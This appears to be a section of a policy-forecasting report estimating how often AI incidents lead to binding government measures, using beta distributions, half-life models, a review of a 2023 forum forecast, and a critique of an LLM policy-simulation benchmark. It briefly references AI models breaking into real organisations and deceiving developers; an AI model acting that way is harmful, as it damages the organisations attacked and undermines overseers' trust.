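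Only one row clearly contradicts the governing-coalition explanation, the fewest for any of the four explanations. But that row contains the only level 5 in the table, so a forecaster who relied on party alone would have missed the most forceful federal action of the four years. Two Republican rows count in the explanation's favor, but both come from one administration. It does worse outside the United States, since Britain's Labour government promised binding rules and didn't deliver them.

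Demonstrated security threats explain the reaction to Mythos Preview well. They don't explain the reaction in 2023, when officials acted on dangers they expected but had not seen, or the reaction to the break-ins, in which models had attacked real organisations. Narrowing the explanation to foreign threats would account for the break-ins and the bans on DeepSeek's app, but still not for the 2023 policy wave, which was the largest.

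A combination of explanations can fit every row, but that fit is weak evidence for it. If each explanation is a yes-or-no condition, four conditions can combine in 16 ways, and five episodes cover at most five of those. A rule that says whether a binding measure follows from each combination therefore has at least 11 untested entries, which can be filled in at least 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways. All of the resulting rules would match the record perfectly, but they would give different predictions for cases such as a Democratic president faced with a model that hacks well and gets little public attention.

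### What two out of five implies

Let p be the probability that an episode like these leads to a binding federal measure on frontier developers within a year. According to the table's coding, ChatGPT and Mythos Preview led to such a measure within a year, and the other three episodes did not.

A standard way to turn this into a range is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before considering the episodes. The forecaster then weights each value by the probability of two successes and three failures at that value, which is proportional to p²(1 − p)³. The result is a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 4, which has a mean of 3/7, or about 43%, and a central 90% interval from about 15% to 73%.

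The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from having five episodes. Different codings move it a long way:

| Coding | Successes | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count only measures that lasted more than a month | 1 of 5 | 0.06 to 0.58 |
| As in the table of episodes | 2 of 5 | 0.15 to 0.73 |
| Leave out the break-ins, whose year ends in July 2027 | 2 of 4 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| Count the subpoenas as a response to the break-ins | 3 of 5 | 0.27 to 0.85 |
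| Also count the chip licences after R1 | 4 of 5 | 0.42 to 0.94 |

Recoding one failure as a success moves the interval from 0.15–0.73 to 0.27–0.85. The last row uses a looser definition, because the chip licences constrained Nvidia rather than AI developers. But someone who asked only about "binding federal measures on AI" would have good reason to include them. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about the record could come from definitions like these rather than from the facts.

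A simulation should also use the whole distribution of p, not just its mean. With p fixed at 3/7, the chance that none of the next three episodes leads to a binding measure is (4/7)³, or about 19%. Averaged over the beta distribution, it is about 24%. The chance that all three do rises from 8% to 12%. Uncertainty about p makes both extremes more likely because a government's responsiveness, whether low or high, tends to affect all three episodes in the same way.

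### Why the record gives no half-life

Biden's order is the only binding federal duty in the table that lasted long enough to show gradual decay. It stayed at level 3 for 448 days, or 14.7 months, and fell to 0 on the day Trump took office. Suppose the response decays by a factor of ρ each month, and a new president then removes a share q of whatever is left. The strength after the handover is

R = 3 × ρ^14.7 × (1 − q)

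The observed value is 0. If q is 1, the equation holds for every possible ρ, so we can't tell from the repeal how quickly the order was fading, or whether it was fading at all.

A forecaster who ignored the election would calculate a half-life of 10.2 months from one ending in 14.7 months (14.7 × ln 2). That is close to the 11 months in this reference's first worked example, but it doesn't support the example because it reflects the timing of American elections. If the Democrats had won in 2024, there might have been no ending to count.

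Adding more measures doesn't improve the estimate much. Including the June export controls gives two endings in 15.3 months and lowers the half-life to 5.3 months. But Commerce lifted those controls after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, so they ended partly because they had worked. China's 2023 measures, the EU's duties on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 are all still in force. If a forecaster pooled every measure that had reached level 3, the half-life would depend mostly on how many foreign and state laws were on the list.

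To separate ρ from q, we would need to observe some measures that fade while the same government stays in office and others that outlast a change of government. The American and British testing institutes each outlasted a change of government, which suggests that q is well below 1 for voluntary measures. We can't use their survival to estimate q for a duty that companies want to escape.

### A forecast from November 2023

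Matthew Barnett (2023) drew on less than a year of this record in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a forum post of 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. He criticised what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", writing that many stories about AI disaster assume society will notice the danger too late or do little about it. He took the order, the Bletchley summit, the Senate hearing and the two public warnings as a clear sign that this assumption was false, because they had all come while AI was still fairly harmless.

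He contrasted his view with two others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, had argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm", meaning no event that would let everyone know that it is time to act and that it is acceptable to say so. Marius Hobbhahn had imagined AI systems causing deaths or hacking a computing cluster, and the public forgetting the news as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had replied that people would react much more strongly, because oil spills are familiar accidents, while AI is poorly understood and keeps getting more powerful.

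Barnett expected regulation to become stricter and broader as capabilities grew and more people feared losing control of AI. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He therefore concluded that people worried about AI risk should spend less effort on getting regulation to happen and more on making it good.

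Three years later, Schubert's prediction about attention looks right. The break-ins of 2026 come close to a real test of Hobbhahn's story, but people did not treat them like an oil spill. Members of Congress introduced bills within days, OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days after a later incident, and 20 governments called for mandatory tests.

His prediction that rules would get steadily stricter held up poorly in Washington, where his leading example lasted less than 15 months. It held up better in Europe, where the constraints on frontier developers kept tightening, and in the American states. The forecast about deception is still unresolved. SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them but doesn't require anyone to test for deception, and Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

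In a reply to the post, JWS, who mostly agreed with Barnett, thought AI safety had become a partly mainstream political issue and that "the genie can't be put back in the bottle". AI safety did remain a political issue, but the policy was reversed. JWS also suggested that estimates of AI risk should include the quality of governance and the attention of politicians as inputs, which is the reason to have a response function.

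A more sceptical commenter feared that governments would delay action, water it down or divert it to lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. That describes much of 2024 and 2025, including the bill Britain never introduced and the path from SB 1047 to SB 53. The commenter also asked for base rates on how often political talk leads to action. Barnett also posted the essay on the Alignment Forum, where another reader worried that a government would pass mostly sensible rules with a large loophole for open models. In August 2026 the White House exempted open models from its review framework.

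Barnett was wrong partly because he wrote in the best week AI safety policy had yet had, and forecasts made at a peak tend to overestimate what comes next. Experts surveyed at a low point were more pessimistic. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American experts over three rounds in January and February 2025, around the time of the repeal and the alarm over DeepSeek R1. The experts rated 11 kinds of measure and became more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them as the rounds went on. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

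The experts may well turn out to be right about that, since Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. But they also rated mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising options. Within about a year and a half, the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic and Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits. These events don't refute the experts, because "least promising" covers desirability as well as feasibility. The events do suggest that informed people in early 2025 gave too little weight to the possibility of a quick reversal, much as Barnett had in late 2023.

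### Simulating the decisions of 2022 to 2025

With so few episodes, it is tempting to use a larger set of smaller decisions. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, built a benchmark for testing whether language models can predict what happens to AI policies and whom the policies affect. An appendix describes an earlier system in which language models play politicians, companies, security agencies and the public. Ten coded variables, such as AI capability, public opinion and the state of the economy, describe the world at each step. The system estimates whether a proposed measure will pass and then updates those variables:

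W(t+1) = f(W(t), A(t), P(t))

W is the state of the world, A is what the actors do, and P here is the policy, not political receptiveness.

Le and colleagues tested the system with a hindcast, running it over 2022 to 2025 after the events had happened. Its output matched 15 of 17 real decisions, or 88%. With only 17 decisions, the 95% interval is about 66% to 97%, by the Wilson method they use for their other results. They claim only that linking the system's parts preserved its accuracy, and they recommend using it to explore scenarios rather than to make predictions.

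Even this modest claim needs care, because language models may have learned the outcomes in training. Le and colleagues asked several models directly about six outcomes from 2023 onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right, and an old version of GPT-3.5 got four, although its training data supposedly ended in September 2021. In a related test of 48 decisions, they described each decision neutrally to limit this problem. Accuracy was 77% overall, 95% on the clear cases and 66% on the hard ones. The scoring was forgiving, since any probability between 25% and 75% counted as correct when the outcome was partial or still pending.

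The researchers also invented eight fictional cases and reversed the incentives in five real ones, and the model gave the expected answer in all 13. In one, they moved a vetoed frontier AI bill to a week after a catastrophic AI attack, and the model gave it an 82% chance of passing. This is good evidence that the model was doing more than recalling the news. But the researchers decided which answers were right, so the test shows that the model's answers fit their theory of politics without showing that the theory is true.

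A simple rule can also score well without foresight. In the main benchmark, a method that used only a measure's jurisdiction reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 (the average of its accuracy on measures that passed and on those that failed). A language model given information about the bill itself reached 0.80, and 0.89 when it was also given the events leading up to it. Much of the apparent skill may therefore reflect the fact that some governments adopt most of what they propose while Congress adopts very little.

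A clean test would use only measures proposed after a model's training data ended. Such a test is hard to run because adoption is visible at once, but a bill has only clearly failed when its legislature adjourns, which can take two years. For a model whose knowledge ended in January 2025, Le and colleagues found 19 usable measures, of which 18 had passed, so always answering "it will pass" would have scored 95%. They have kept 68 dated predictions to check after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027, and those results will be much more informative than the hindcast.

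The appendix also includes a language model's estimates of the chance that a licence for training frontier models would be adopted: 8% in normal times and 82% after an attack on a power grid. Le and colleagues warn that these are scenario estimates and that only their order and direction are meaningful, so the size of the increase should not be used as data in a risk forecast. Elsewhere in the same appendix, however, they conclude that controls on frontier models would stay hard to adopt even after a cyber incident.

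Even a perfect hindcast of this kind would leave most of the response function unknown, because it predicts only whether a measure passes. Biden's order and the EU AI Act both count as adopted, although the order was revoked within 15 months and the Act became stricter.

### Problems that better coding won't fix

The five episodes are not independent. Trump was president for the last three, the same few companies appear throughout, and one response can shape the next. The testing institute founded after ChatGPT was available to examine Mythos Preview, and people still remembered the June export controls when the break-ins came to light. As a rough correction, n episodes whose outcomes have an average correlation of r count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.25, which is only a guess, the five episodes count as 2.5, and the 90% interval for p widens to about 0.11 to 0.81.

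Hindsight also influenced the choice of triggers. People remember ChatGPT and Mythos Preview partly because governments reacted to them. The list omits GPT-5, a clear advance in August 2025. If a fuller list added five releases that led to no binding federal measure, the record would be 2 out of 10 and the interval would fall to about 0.08 to 0.47. A fair test would choose episodes by a rule that ignores the reaction, such as including every release that raises the best score on a capability index by a set amount.

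No episode killed large numbers of people or did damage on the scale considered in risk forecasts. The record therefore can't test the belief that a catastrophe would bring a much stronger response, as nuclear accidents and plane crashes did in their industries. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior about the response to a catastrophe still has it after all five episodes, with a 90% interval of 0.05 to 0.95. Extrapolating linearly from smaller scares would hide this uncertainty and could err in either direction, because a disaster might unite governments behind strict controls or convince them that they must reach more powerful AI before a rival does.

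Finally, the people involved learn from each episode. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when officials asked, two weeks after seeing what happened when Anthropic refused. Commerce officials now know that export controls can take a model offline worldwide. Technology investors created a political fund after watching states pass AI laws, and supporters of AI safety created their own. These changes affect how the next episode will go, so even an exact estimate of how Washington behaved in 2023 might be a poor guide to 2027. More episodes would reduce the sampling error but not solve this problem, because older episodes would become less relevant as new ones arrived.

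### What a modeller can defend

Leaving society's reaction out of a forecast is no safer than guessing it. It means setting p to 0, yet governments have acted at least once under any reasonable coding of the episodes. For a scare without mass casualties, a range for p of about 0.1 to 0.8 would cover sampling error and some of the dependence between episodes. The response to a real catastrophe needs its own range, and the episodes give no reason to make that range narrow.

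The model should represent political regimes separately. For example, an executive measure adopted in January 2027 would take effect 24 months before the next scheduled change of president. With a constant half-life of 10.2 months, only 20% of the measure would remain by then. In a model with regimes, it stays at full strength until the handover unless the administration withdraws it, as happened after 18 days in June 2026. If the other party has a 50% chance of winning, and would then repeal the measure with a probability between 20% and 100%, the measure has a 50% to 90% chance of surviving the handover. These inputs are also assumptions, but readers can see and dispute them more easily than a half-life. Statutes need different inputs because legislators can't undo them in a day.

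Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of advanced AI lack resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and advise planners to decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider. Modellers of the policy response could likewise write down now what will count as a binding measure, which kinds of release or incident will count as episodes, and how long a government has to respond. The next episode would then be a proper test, unlike the first five.

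A sensitivity test shows which of these uncertainties matter. Say the risk of some catastrophe is 10% without any policy response, and a response that is in force when the danger arrives removes a share e of it. The risk is then

10% × (1 − p × s × e)

where s is the chance that the response survives until it is needed. With e at 0.5, the pessimistic values p = 0.15 and s = 0.2 give a risk of 9.9%, and the optimistic values p = 0.73 and s = 1 give 6.4%. Keeping those optimistic values and changing e from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the risk from 9.3% to 3.4%. How well a measure works can therefore matter more than whether governments adopt it, and none of the five episodes provides an estimate of e.
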